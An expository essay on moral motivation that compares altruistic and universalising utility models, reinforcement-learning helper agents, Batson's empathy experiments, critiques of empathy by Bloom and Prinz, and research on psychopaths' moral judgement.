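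Human judgements may motivate people directly, and Suikkanen offers an evolutionary argument that they do. In his example, a group hunts by locating animals, chasing them and releasing traps. Everyone would prefer to release the traps, because it is the easiest job. The hunters can discuss who ought to do what, but their agreement is useful only if it changes what each is motivated to do. Suikkanen argues that natural selection would favour judgements that produce motivation directly over judgements that need another mental state to do so, because the direct mechanism has fewer ways to fail. His argument concerns words like "ought" and "reason" in general, and he leaves specifically moral concepts aside.

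If this is correct, people may be able to act on a judgement without a separate desire to do what they ought. But their judgements would have this power because it helped their ancestors plan and cooperate. A mind with a different history might know which acts people call right, and why, and remain unmoved. On the simplest version of the view Suikkanen defends, such a mind would not be making genuine normative judgements, though not because it lacked information.

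## Can behaviour show which motive an agent has?

A person who helps out of compassion and a person who helps because she judges it right may do exactly the same thing, so a good deed is weak evidence of the motive behind it. Asking people why they helped is not much better, since they may flatter themselves or not know. Researchers therefore change the situation in a way that should affect only one motive, and check whether the behaviour changes. Kant did this in a thought experiment, imagining a philanthropist whose grief took away his sympathy. Economists and computer scientists have since tried it with actual choices.

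### Altruists and universalisers

Economists describe a motive with a utility function, a formula that ranks an agent's options. An altruist adds the other person's payoff to her own, multiplied by a weight *a*:

U = own payoff + *a* × other's payoff

If *a* is 0 she is selfish, and if *a* is 1 she counts the other person's gains as much as her own.

In 2013 Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull described a different agent, which they called *homo moralis*. She considers what she would get if everyone acted as she does, and gives that a weight *k*:

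U = (1 − *k*) × own payoff + *k* × own payoff if everyone acted alike

For larger groups, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) defines the agent's utility as the payoff she would expect if each of the others had a probability *k* of switching to her strategy. She is selfish when *k* is 0, and when *k* is 1 she does whatever would be best for her if everyone did it. Economists call this concern Kantian, though the resemblance is loose. Kant asked whether a person could will her maxim as a law for everyone, not whether she would profit if everyone followed it, so "universaliser" is a safer name.

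In some games these two agents behave identically. Suppose each unit a player gives to a common pot returns 0.75 to each of two players. A player who gives one unit loses 0.25 overall, and the other player gains 0.75. The altruist gives if 0.75*a* is more than 0.25, so *a* must exceed 1/3. The universaliser also considers what would happen if both players gave a unit. Each would give 1 and receive 1.50, for a gain of 0.50. She gives if 0.50*k* is more than 0.25(1 − *k*), so *k* must also exceed 1/3. An observer who saw one of them give couldn't tell from that which formula she was using.

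The same problem affects dictator games, which many experimenters use to measure altruism. In these games, one player decides how much money to give to a passive recipient. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2021) shows that if the experimenter multiplies each gift by *m*, an altruist gives everything when *a* exceeds 1/*m*, and a universaliser gives everything when *k* exceeds 1/*m*. Some of the giving that experimenters have attributed to altruism could therefore come from universalising.

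The two motives can lead to different choices in a different game. Each player can pay 1 towards a joint project. Both receive 3 if both pay, and neither receives anything otherwise. One player knows that the other will not pay. If she is an altruist, she will keep her money, however large *a* is, because paying would cost her 1 and do nothing for the other player. If she is a universaliser, she also considers that each would gain 2 if both paid. She pays if 2*k* is more than 1 − *k*, which again means that *k* exceeds 1/3.

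Her payment is an odd sort of good deed because it benefits nobody. Someone who judged that she ought to do whatever helps people most would keep her money, as the altruist does, but she would be acting on a moral judgement. The game therefore separates two formulas, but it separates empathy from moral judgement only if the judgement is about what everyone should do. Altruism cannot explain why a player pays in this game, but a player who refuses may still have firm moral principles.

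It is also hard for an experimenter to ensure that a player expects the other not to pay. If an altruist thinks the other player will pay with probability *p*, paying changes her own expected payoff by 3*p* − 1 and the other player's by 3*p*. When *a* is 1, she will pay if *p* exceeds 1/6. A slightly hopeful altruist can therefore look like a universaliser, and so can someone who wrongly assumes that other people will do whatever she does. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to know what the players believe.

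### Estimates from real players

In a later version of their paper, Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) report an experiment that measured these beliefs. At Tilburg University, 136 people played 18 two-person games for money: six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six trust games and six ultimatum games. Participants stated what they would do in each role and what they thought others would do, and they could earn money for accurate predictions. The experimenters matched them randomly and anonymously, so they had little reason to worry about their reputations.

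In one of the trust games, both players get 30 points if the first mover does not invest. If she invests, the second mover can keep most of the proceeds, which leaves her with 10 points and him with 90. Or he can give back enough that both end up with the same amount, either 50 or 70 depending on the version. An altruistic first mover who is sure that he will keep most of the proceeds should make the same choice in both versions, because they differ only in an outcome she does not expect.

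The difference between the two versions can affect whether a universaliser invests, if she would herself give money back. She is equally likely to play either role, so by investing she expects to lose 10 points, half of the 20 she would lose as first mover. But if both players invested and gave back, she would be 20 points better off in the 50-point version and 40 points better off in the 70-point version. Provided that she does not mind ending up behind, she invests in the 50-point version if her weight *k* is at least 1/3, and in the 70-point version if it is at least 1/5. A player with a weight of 1/4 would therefore invest in the 70-point version but not in the 50-point one.

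Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated each participant's weight, *k*, from all 18 games. They set aside 24 people whose choices fitted the model badly. Among the other 112, *k* ranged from −0.16 to 0.72, with a median of 0.10. The data also supported dividing people into two types. About 62% disliked having either more or less than the other player, and about 38% minded only having less. Both types had a *k* of 0.10, and neither was purely selfish. Allowing for reciprocity, meaning that players might respond differently to kind and unkind moves, barely changed the estimates of *k*.

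So there is some evidence of universalising, but its influence is modest. A player with a *k* of 0.10 and no other concern for anyone would neither give to the common pot nor pay for the joint project. Universalising also does not always favour equal treatment. In the ultimatum games, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. A universaliser who is equally likely to be in either role would expect 50 points from any split that everyone accepted, whether equal or unequal. Universalising therefore gives her no reason to prefer an equal split, and self-interest leads her to propose an unequal one.

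The estimates above also depend on the assumption that players are indifferent to risk. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed instead that players are risk-averse, the model fitted better, and the *k* that best described the whole group rose from 0.10 to 0.20. The group's average dislike of being ahead disappeared, and about 41% of people now seemed to enjoy it. The assumption matters because someone who proposes an equal split may care about equality, or may only be afraid that the other player will refuse anything less. The evidence that people universalise and that they dislike being behind held under both assumptions.

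Refusing a low offer can also look principled when it involves spite, because the player loses money by refusing. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) examines refusals using van Leeuwen and Alger's data. In its model, nobody refuses a positive offer without some spite, a wish for the other player to have less. Universalising makes spiteful people hold out for more, but would not lead anyone to refuse by itself.

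Gouri Suresh and Studtmann (2025), in *Angels and devils on our shoulders*, object to making *k* a fixed part of a player's utility function, because she then just maximises that function and has no opportunity to consider whether to be moral. In their framework, a player chooses a moral principle and an action together, and she may choose at random between selfishness and the principle, with probabilities that depend on the payoffs. With empathy as the principle, players in their prisoner's dilemma cooperate more as the stakes rise and less as the temptation to defect rises. A person whose behaviour is partly moral might therefore have a small, constant *k*, or might follow a principle fully on some occasions and ignore it on others.

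This objection matters for whether judgement can replace a built-in drive. Alger and Weibull argue that natural selection favours agents with some degree of universalising. If they are right, a positive *k* could be an inherited bias, like parental affection, and people could have it without having reached any conclusion about right and wrong. A positive *k* could also come from training. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fits a similar formula to fine-tuned language-model agents, so their weights in the formula can be compared with those of van Leeuwen and Alger's participants. A model would receive a high *k* whether it had only learned to imitate a universaliser's choices or had worked out the principle for itself.

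### Labels and brain connections

An experimenter can also keep the payoffs fixed and change only how the options are described. Valerio Capraro and David Rand (2018) did this by changing which option was labelled the moral one. The label changes neither the altruist's calculation nor the universaliser's, so if people follow it, something else must be influencing them. They may care about doing right as such, or want to avoid feeling guilty. They might also want approval, since they can guess from the label what the experimenter thinks of each option. Van Leeuwen and Alger used neutral labels throughout, which avoids these influences but leaves participants to notice for themselves that a choice has a moral side.

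In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Grit Hein and colleagues compared brain connectivity (roughly, how activity in one region relates to activity in another) when people helped out of empathy and when they helped out of reciprocity. Such comparisons might distinguish motives that lead to the same choice. But researchers can match a pattern of connectivity to a motive only if they already have another way of knowing which motive was present, so any mistake in identifying the motive carries over to the interpretation of the scans. Reciprocity is also a poor stand-in for moral judgement, because people return favours out of gratitude or to stay on good terms. A scan that perfectly distinguished reciprocity from empathy might still not show what helping from moral judgement alone looks like.

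### Avoiding information

People who care about doing good should want to know whether they are doing it. *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (Rabin, 1995) builds a theoretical model around this idea, using the example of a shopper who likes grapes but suspects their growers exploit farm workers. Her pleasure in eating them is *v*, on a scale where certain harm to the workers counts as 1, and she thinks the probability of harm is *q*.

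One kind of shopper cares about the harm itself. She buys grapes if *q* is no greater than *v*. Another kind cares only about her own pleasure, but obeys an inner rule against buying grapes when harm is too likely. If that rule sets the limit at *v*, the two shoppers buy grapes in the same circumstances. As long as their beliefs stay fixed, nobody could tell them apart by watching what they buy.

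The two shoppers behave differently when they can find out more. Suppose that *v* is 0.5, *q* is 0.4, and information is free. The caring shopper finds out whether the grapes are harmless and buys only if they are, so she has a 60% chance of buying and never harms anyone. The rule-bound shopper already considers herself permitted to buy, so she has nothing to gain from learning more. She buys without checking, with a 40% chance of contributing to harm.

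If *q* is 0.6 instead, the rule forbids her to buy, so she now wants evidence, but only enough to lower her suspicion to 0.5. The best source for her purposes would do this 80% of the time and otherwise show her that the grapes are harmful. She would then buy 80% of the time, and half of those purchases would cause harm. The caring shopper would again learn the whole truth, and would buy only 40% of the time.

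Rabin's model also predicts that a selfish shopper who is made to read a report on farm labour will ignore it, while a caring shopper will have read it already if it was easy to get. People who avoid the report but stop buying the product once they have to read it are probably treating morality as a constraint. Rabin added that laboratory experiments tend to make the moral stakes obvious, so they may exaggerate how much morality affects people in situations where excuses are easier to find. The same caution applies to the games at Tilburg.

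The difference disappears if the rule-bound shopper also holds herself responsible for how she gathers information. She will then investigate as thoroughly as the caring shopper, so we can't tell from her willingness to investigate which kind of shopper she is. Rabin's distinction also does not match the one between empathy and judgement. His rule-bound shopper is pursuing her own interests, whereas someone who wants to do right for its own sake has good reason to find out what is right. People who feel for others may also look away because of personal distress, which Daniel Batson designed his escape experiments to distinguish from empathic concern.

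### Raising the cost

Another approach is to make helping harder, or remove a possible reward for it, and see who continues. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a charity volunteer who may want to help the community or only to impress a date. If the organisers send the date to work elsewhere and the volunteer goes home, the motive is fairly clear. Psychologists use a similar method with animals, making them work harder and harder for a reward until they give up.

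Mao and colleagues proposed two conditions for concluding that one agent acts more morally than another. The more moral agent should be less sensitive than the other to rising costs when its behaviour is morally relevant, such as helping, and it should respond normally to rising costs when its behaviour is morally neutral. Without the second condition, an agent that never adjusts to costs could pass the test.

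They tried the method on artificial agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. In a simulated orchard, a tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it. A short agent could digest only yellow fruit, could not reach the trees, and succeeded in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The tall agent could help by picking a yellow fruit that the short agent had failed to get and dropping it for the short agent to eat. A desert separated the yellow fruit from the red, and the tall agent could not eat while crossing it, so widening the desert meant that helping left the tall agent less time to eat.

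The researchers trained three tall agents, each with a penalty for getting more reward than the short agent. The penalty was 0.75 for agent A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. A wider desert made helping harder, and the desert was up to 15 units wide in training and up to 20 in the test. Agent A consistently helped more than agent B as the desert grew. Agent C stopped helping altogether once there was any desert.

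Mao and colleagues thought it was too early to conclude anything from this result about the agents' moral cognition. They had not yet tested any morally neutral behaviour, so they could not rule out that agent A was simply inflexible. They also suspected that the tall agents would behave in much the same way if the short agent were not there.

A test of neutral behaviour would not have shown which kind of motive the agents had either. All three had the same built-in incentive in different strengths, and the one with the strongest incentive accepted the greatest sacrifices, so the test measured how strong a motive was. People's motives also vary in strength. A mother may endure almost anything for her child out of love, while a man who sincerely judges that he ought to give blood may stop when the clinic moves across town. To tell whether someone persists out of feeling or judgement, an experimenter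 would have to weaken one separately, for instance by keeping the person in need out of sight, and then make helping harder.

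## Does empathy make people act well?

In 1981 Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran an experiment to test an old suspicion that people help others only to relieve their own distress. They varied how much people felt for someone in need and how easily they could walk away from her. John Aubrey's *Brief Lives* tells how Thomas Hobbes gave alms to a beggar and explained that relieving the man's distress also relieved his own distress at seeing it. If that was his only motive, avoiding the sight of the beggar would have served him just as well.

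Batson explained such help differently. His empathy-altruism hypothesis, which Batson and Shaw (1991) defend in *Evidence for Altruism*, is that people who feel empathy for someone want to benefit that person as an end in itself. By "empathy" Batson means empathic concern, not personal distress.

### Changing places with Elaine

In the first experiment of *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), 44 students each watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she tried to do a task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After two trials, she explained that a childhood accident had made her unusually sensitive to shocks. An assistant then suggested that the student watching might take Elaine's place.

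Batson told half the students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials. The others could refuse and leave. Earlier work suggested that people feel more for those who resemble them, so he varied the students' concern by giving each one a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers either closely matched the student's own or were very different.

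| Elaine's answers | Leaving | Helping expected if students want to end their own discomfort | Helping expected if concern makes students want to help her | Students who agreed to take the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
| Different | Hard | High | High | 64% |
| Similar | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| Similar | Hard | High | High | 82% |

The two explanations make different predictions only for students who felt concern and could easily leave. If these students had wanted to end their own discomfort, most should have left, since that was less unpleasant than taking the shocks. But ten of the eleven agreed to change places with Elaine. The students who had little in common with her behaved more as Hobbes would expect, since far fewer of them helped when they could leave.

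Similarity might have affected something other than concern, so the second experiment kept Elaine's answers the same and changed how students interpreted their feelings. Batson gave everyone a harmless pill. He told some students that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they attributed any tenderness to the pill and took the rest of their reaction to be distress. He told the others that it would make them uneasy, so they attributed any distress to the pill and took the rest to be concern. When leaving was easy, 83% of those who thought they were feeling concern helped, compared with 33% of those who thought they were distressed.

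The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes a later version in which Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even students who felt considerable concern for the victim now tended to leave if they could. This suggests that concern may do little to make people help when they would suffer for it. It does not refute the hypothesis, though, because a real wish to help someone can be weaker than a wish to avoid pain.

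### Other explanations of the helping

Batson assumed that students who left would stop feeling bad. This may be false when concern is strong, since few people could walk away from their own mother in distress and think no more about it. Students who expected to keep thinking about Elaine might have helped her for their own peace of mind. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could stop thinking about a victim. People who felt more concern were still more likely to help, even when they expected stopping to be easy.

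People might also help because they fear disapproval, especially when they think others expect them to feel sympathy. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student. Some tried to imagine how she felt, and others tried to read the notes objectively. All then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her. In one version, they replied in sealed envelopes, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. In the other, both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. Students who had imagined her feelings offered more time in both versions.

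The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, however, that no experiment has ruled out fear of divine punishment, which people might feel even when sealed envelopes hide their choices from everyone else. People might also help to avoid feeling guilty. In 1988 Batson's team tested this by telling some people that most others had refused to help, which gave them an excuse to refuse too. The excuse reduced helping much more among people who felt little concern than among those who felt more.

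Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) argued that people who feel for someone begin to see themselves in that person, so helping is not really for somebody else. They asked participants to choose the pair of overlapping circles that best represented the relationship, and asked how readily they would say "we". These answers predicted helping, and concern added nothing to the prediction. Batson's team replied that the studies had methodological flaws, and found a clear effect of concern on helping in two experiments that avoided those flaws. In any case, people can choose overlapping circles without believing that they and the other person are one, and a student who believed she was Elaine would see no point in changing places with her.

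Most of these experiments were small, but a preregistered study in 2018 by William McAuliffe and colleagues confirmed the link between empathy and helping in 680 people online. The experiments usually tell some participants to stay objective and others to imagine someone's feelings. The first instruction lowers concern, but the second does not clearly raise it above its ordinary level. Some experiments may therefore show what happens when people hold back a concern they would normally feel.

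Ruling out selfish motives does not prove that the students were altruists, because they may have been following a moral principle, a motive Batson calls principlism. He wrote in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence that anyone's ultimate goal is ever to uphold a principle, but also of none that rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls his conclusion premature, and adds that people may also want to comply with countless other cultural norms.

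A general principle of relieving suffering does not easily explain the results, because Elaine suffered just as much when her answers differed from the student's. An explanation based on principle would also have to assume that concern reminded students of the principle, or that the principle favoured people like themselves. Only 18% of students helped when they felt little concern and could leave, which seems to count against the view that judgement is enough. But nobody asked the students who left whether they thought they ought to help.

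### Empathy and everyday behaviour

Outside such experiments, people with more empathy behave only slightly better on average. Researchers usually report this relationship as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if two things are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they go together perfectly. The square of *r* is the share of the variation in one that goes with variation in the other.

*Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) combined results from 124 papers with 74,797 participants. The correlation with giving was 0.25 for empathy, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in giving, and 0.34 for effectiveness. Results differed considerably between studies, so neither figure is a safe prediction for a particular appeal.

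The relationship with aggression is weaker. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (Vachon, Lynam and Johnson, 2014) combined 106 results from adults, including students and criminals, and found a correlation of −0.11. Empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in aggression. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. Vachon and colleagues found the weak relationship surprising because many treatments for aggressive offenders try to increase empathy.

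Criminals score lower on empathy than other people, but the gap is larger for understanding feelings than for sharing them. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014), which covered 38 studies, found a gap of 0.43 standard deviations for cognitive empathy (understanding others' feelings) and 0.19 for affective empathy (sharing them). If sharing a victim's pain were the main thing that kept people from crime, we would expect the opposite pattern. Differences in intelligence or social class may also explain some of the gap. Jolliffe and Farrington's *Empathy and offending* (2004) found that it largely disappeared once studies accounted for either one.

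Most of this research relies on people's ratings of their own empathy. People may call themselves soft-hearted because they would like to be, and those who really are may still feel nothing for a colleague they are about to insult. The students who watched Elaine, by contrast, were reacting to a particular person when they could help her. This may be why concern made such a large difference in Batson's experiments while general empathy predicts so little.

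A correlation between empathy and helping also doesn't show which causes the other. *Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) examines the possibility that less wealthy people help others to secure support for themselves later, and become more empathetic as a result. If so, an empathetic helper might have first helped for self-interested reasons.

### Moving one child up the list

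Helping someone is not always the right thing to do, particularly when others need the help more. This point is central to two works called *Against Empathy*, one by the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2011) and the other by the psychologist Paul Bloom (2016). Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight that shows one person clearly and leaves everyone else in the dark. In his example, a vaccine makes a little girl called Rebecca Smith seriously ill. People who see her suffer may want to stop the vaccination programme, even if a dozen other children would then die. Nobody can feel for those children in the same way, because nobody knows who they will be.

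Prinz argues that people do not need empathy to make moral judgements. For example, most of us think it would be wrong to kill a healthy person and use his organs to save five patients, even though there are more patients to empathise with. He also doubts that empathy is a very strong motive, and thinks anger at injustice often moves people more. He still believes that moral judgements depend on emotions such as anger and guilt, so he would replace empathy with other feelings.

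Batson provided some of the best evidence for the charge that empathy makes people partial. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), he and his colleagues played students an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a waiting list for treatment that would make her remaining life more comfortable. The students could move her to the front, but this would delay treatment for children who had waited longer or needed it more. Of the students who had tried to listen objectively, 33% moved her, compared with 73% of those who had imagined her feelings.

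In another experiment in the same paper, participants had to allocate something among several people. Those who favoured the person they felt for agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy had not changed their opinion about what was fair, but they acted against it. Batson concluded that concern for a person and concern for justice are separate motives, which can conflict with each other and with self-interest.

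People also tend to feel more empathy for members of their own group. *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe, 2017) examined Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees, and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. Empathy for the other group predicted more willingness to help it and less willingness to see it harmed, while empathy for one's own group predicted the reverse. A programme that made people more empathetic might therefore do harm if it mainly increased their empathy for their own group.

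Charitable donors also favour their own group. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, found a preference of 0.52 standard deviations in a large American sample. That experiment was about giving rather than empathy, and some donors may be partial on principle rather than from feeling, because they judge that they owe more to people close to them.

People with more empathy are not always more biased in whom they help, which partly answers Bloom. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law and colleagues (2026) tested 176 ordinary adults and two groups of unusually altruistic people. Among the ordinary adults, those with more empathic ability were more generous in a task about sharing money with close and distant people, and they gave a larger percentage of their income to charity. Across the study, reasoning ability and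 empathy each predicted fairer and more effective helping.

This is consistent with the waiting-list experiment. Batson directed students' attention to one child and gave them no comparable information about the others, whereas Law measured a general ability that people could apply to anyone. An empathetic hospital administrator might think about and feel for every child on the list, but she would still need some way other than empathy to decide which one should go first.

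### One victim and many

Bloom also argues that empathy is insensitive to numbers. The usual evidence is the identifiable victim effect, the finding that people give more to one named person than to many anonymous ones. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic reported a well-known example in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They gave participants five dollars and a chance to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14.

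This finding now looks much less secure. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with about a thousand Americans in *Revisiting and rethinking the identifiable victim effect*, a registered report, meaning that a journal approved the methods before anyone knew the results. They found essentially no difference between the two kinds of appeal. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016), *The identifiable victim effect*, had found an average correlation of only 0.05. A named child may still help some appeals, but the effect is too small and uncertain to show that empathy generally makes people ignore numbers. The evidence about Sheri is separate, because those students had to choose between one child and others.

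When people feel less for large numbers of victims, they may be protecting themselves. Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne tested this in *Escaping affect* (2011) by asking people about either one or eight children in need. Participants who expected a request for money reported less compassion for the eight than for the one, presumably because helping eight would cost more. Participants who expected no request did not show this difference. In *Empathy is hard work* (2019), Cameron and colleagues repeatedly let people choose between describing a person in a photograph and trying to feel what that person felt. Participants chose to empathise only about a third of the time, but did so more often if they believed they were good at it.

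Jamil Zaki argues in *Empathy: A motivated account* (2014) that people often approach or avoid empathy for reasons of their own. If so, they could sometimes direct empathy, which Bloom compares to a spotlight, at better targets. Kant similarly advised people to seek out sickrooms and debtors' prisons. But the empathy someone feels on reaching a sickroom does not explain why she decided to go. She must already have had a motive, such as a judgement that the patients matter or a wish to impress her neighbours, though empathy may strengthen it once she arrives.

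### Compassion without shared pain

Bloom objects to affective empathy but still wants people to care about others. He recommends what he calls rational compassion, in which people care about others' welfare and reason about how to promote it. A doctor can want a frightened patient to recover without becoming frightened herself, and she will probably help the patient more if she stays calm.

Some evidence suggests that compassion is easier to sustain than sharing others' suffering. In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, Olga Klimecki and colleagues (2014) trained people to share the suffering they saw in films, and then trained them in compassion. The first training increased unpleasant feelings, and the second reduced them and increased pleasant ones. Simply Psychology's *Empathy, Sympathy, And Emotion Regulation* summarises a related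 study of children and adolescents by Yavuz and colleagues (2024). Those who could manage their emotions well tended to have more sympathy, with a correlation of 0.24, but the correlation between managing emotions and sharing others' feelings was only 0.04.

Given this distinction, much of Bloom's criticism doesn't apply to Batson's main finding, because the students who helped Elaine acted on concern rather than shared pain. The distinction is less useful against the charge of partiality, because Batson measured the same kind of concern in the waiting-list experiment, and the students who moved Sheri up the list were being compassionate in the ordinary sense. Compassion may spare people some exhaustion, but it will not make them fair on its own, so rational compassion has to rely on reasoning for fairness.

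### Noticing, understanding and wanting to help

A person can have good principles and fail to see that they apply. In *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1991), the philosopher Lawrence Blum describes John and Joan, sitting on an underground train while a woman stands nearby with two full shopping bags. John sees her, but only Joan notices that she is uncomfortable. John might gladly give up his seat if someone pointed this out, so his failure to act need not come from a lack of concern or sense of duty.

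If empathy's main use is to direct attention in this way, other things could partly replace it. John could make a habit of looking around for people who need a seat, and a charity can tell donors about a famine they would not otherwise have heard of. Knowing what someone needs is a further step, and it may require cognitive empathy. Someone with a broken leg may want company more than flowers, and a visitor who finds this hard to guess can ask. But he will only think to ask if he realises he might be wrong, and some people will not admit what they need.

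The Elaine experiments suggest that concern also motivates people to help. All the students saw the same recording and heard the same explanation, and the assistant asked each of them directly to help. Those who had little in common with Elaine may have paid less attention to her, but they almost certainly noticed that she was suffering. Most of them still left when leaving was easy, and more information about the shocks would probably not have changed that.

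People may also help from motives other than concern. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-old children will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped, even if they have to leave a new toy. Batson told the National Humanities Center (2009) that much of the helping by young children is probably not based on empathy, and that his hypothesis allows for other sources of altruism. But the waiting-list experiment does not identify a motive that could replace empathy. Two-thirds of the students who listened objectively made the fair decision to leave Sheri where she was, but that decision required them to do nothing.

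## How do people with impaired empathy or emotion behave?

Batson's experiments changed how much students felt for someone, but only for a few minutes. These students had felt concern for others all their lives, so the results don't show how someone who had felt little or none would act. Philosophers have looked for evidence in three groups. They have cited people with psychopathy to argue that a person can know right from wrong and not care, autistic people to argue that a person can be conscientious without empathy, and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the lower forehead, to argue that a moral judgement can lose its power to motivate.

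The table gives a rough picture of each group. Individuals vary a great deal, and researchers dispute several of the entries.

| Group | Difficulties | Strengths | Moral judgement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with high psychopathy scores | Empathic concern, guilt and often self-control | Knowledge of social and moral rules | Close to other people's on most tests | Often callous or criminal |
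| Autistic people | Working out quickly what non-autistic people think and feel | Often affective empathy and concern | Separate moral from merely conventional wrongs | Often conscientious, sometimes strict about rules |
| Patients with ventromedial damage from adulthood | Emotional responses and everyday decisions | Intelligence and knowledge of moral rules | Normal on most tests, but readier to approve of harming one person to save several | Irresponsible and tactless, seldom violent |

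### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley popularised the idea of psychopathy in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). According to The Marshall Project (2025), he was still frustrated when he died in 1984 that most researchers rejected the idea or could not agree on a definition. By then the psychologist Robert Hare had developed a checklist, and his 1991 revision, the PCL-R, is now the standard measure. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 40. The items cover feelings and relationships, such as shallow emotion and lack of remorse, as well as impulsiveness, irresponsibility and past offences. Only one item covers callousness and lack of empathy, so two people with the same total may differ greatly in how much they feel for others.

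Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, tested 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 men with no convictions. They gave everyone 21 moral dilemmas. Some involved harm at a distance, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. Others involved direct physical harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups were less willing to cause direct harm than harm at a distance. The psychopathic offenders' answers did not differ significantly from the other groups', either on the dilemmas or when the researchers asked how important it is to keep a promise or not to steal. In a stress test, levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and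 her colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand moral distinctions without normal emotions, but do not care about those distinctions.

The study included only 14 psychopathic offenders, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the 11 dilemmas about physically harming one person to benefit others, the psychopathic offenders approved of the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often. Who was in the group is also unclear, because Cima and colleagues report an average PCL-R score of 27 with a standard deviation of 8.6, which is impossible if every member reached the cut-off of 26.

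The wording of the dilemmas matters too. Each ended with a "Would you" question, which is about what the person would choose, and people can answer this differently from a question about what is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy and colleagues, 2013) found in 102 students that psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do, but not what they judged acceptable.

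The other offenders in the Dutch study also complicate its conclusion. About a third of them had committed murder, compared with 29% of the psychopathic group. They too gave normal answers to the dilemmas, and they had normal stress responses. If giving normal answers but behaving badly proves that psychopaths don't care, it should prove the same about these men. It seems more likely that many of them cared somewhat and acted badly anyway.

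Another test measures whether people can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a waiter for no reason is a moral wrong, while wearing pyjamas to a restaurant only breaks a convention. Most people think hitting the waiter would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair found that adult psychopathic offenders tended to treat both kinds of act as equally forbidden. They may not have seen the difference, or they may have condemned everything to impress the researcher.

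To make this strategy useless, Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, told 109 offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to sort the list. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did. In *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy objects that telling them the proportion made the task easier. He argues that an intelligent person can sort the acts by remembering how others talk about them, noting that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in performance. Offenders with higher scores on the emotional items of the checklist did worse. Levy thinks that they had to rely on their own judgement when intelligence was not enough, and that this judgement was poor because they felt so little.

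Across the research, psychopathy is only weakly linked to unusual moral judgement. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.14, or about 2% of the variation. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. Most participants were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires about themselves, and the seven samples of offenders included fewer than 400 people. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to sacrifice one person for several as atypical judgement, though a utilitarian would say it is often right.

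### Knowing the rules and accepting them

Tests in which people classify acts can't easily distinguish someone who thinks theft is wrong from someone who only knows that other people condemn it. Psychopathic people differ more from others on questionnaires about which considerations matter to them when deciding whether something is wrong. In a separate analysis of these questionnaires, Marshall's team found that psychopathy had a correlation of −0.26 with concern about harm and −0.17 with concern about fairness. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011), in *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, studied 222 male offenders and also found that those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. Their support for authority, loyalty and purity did not fall in the same way.

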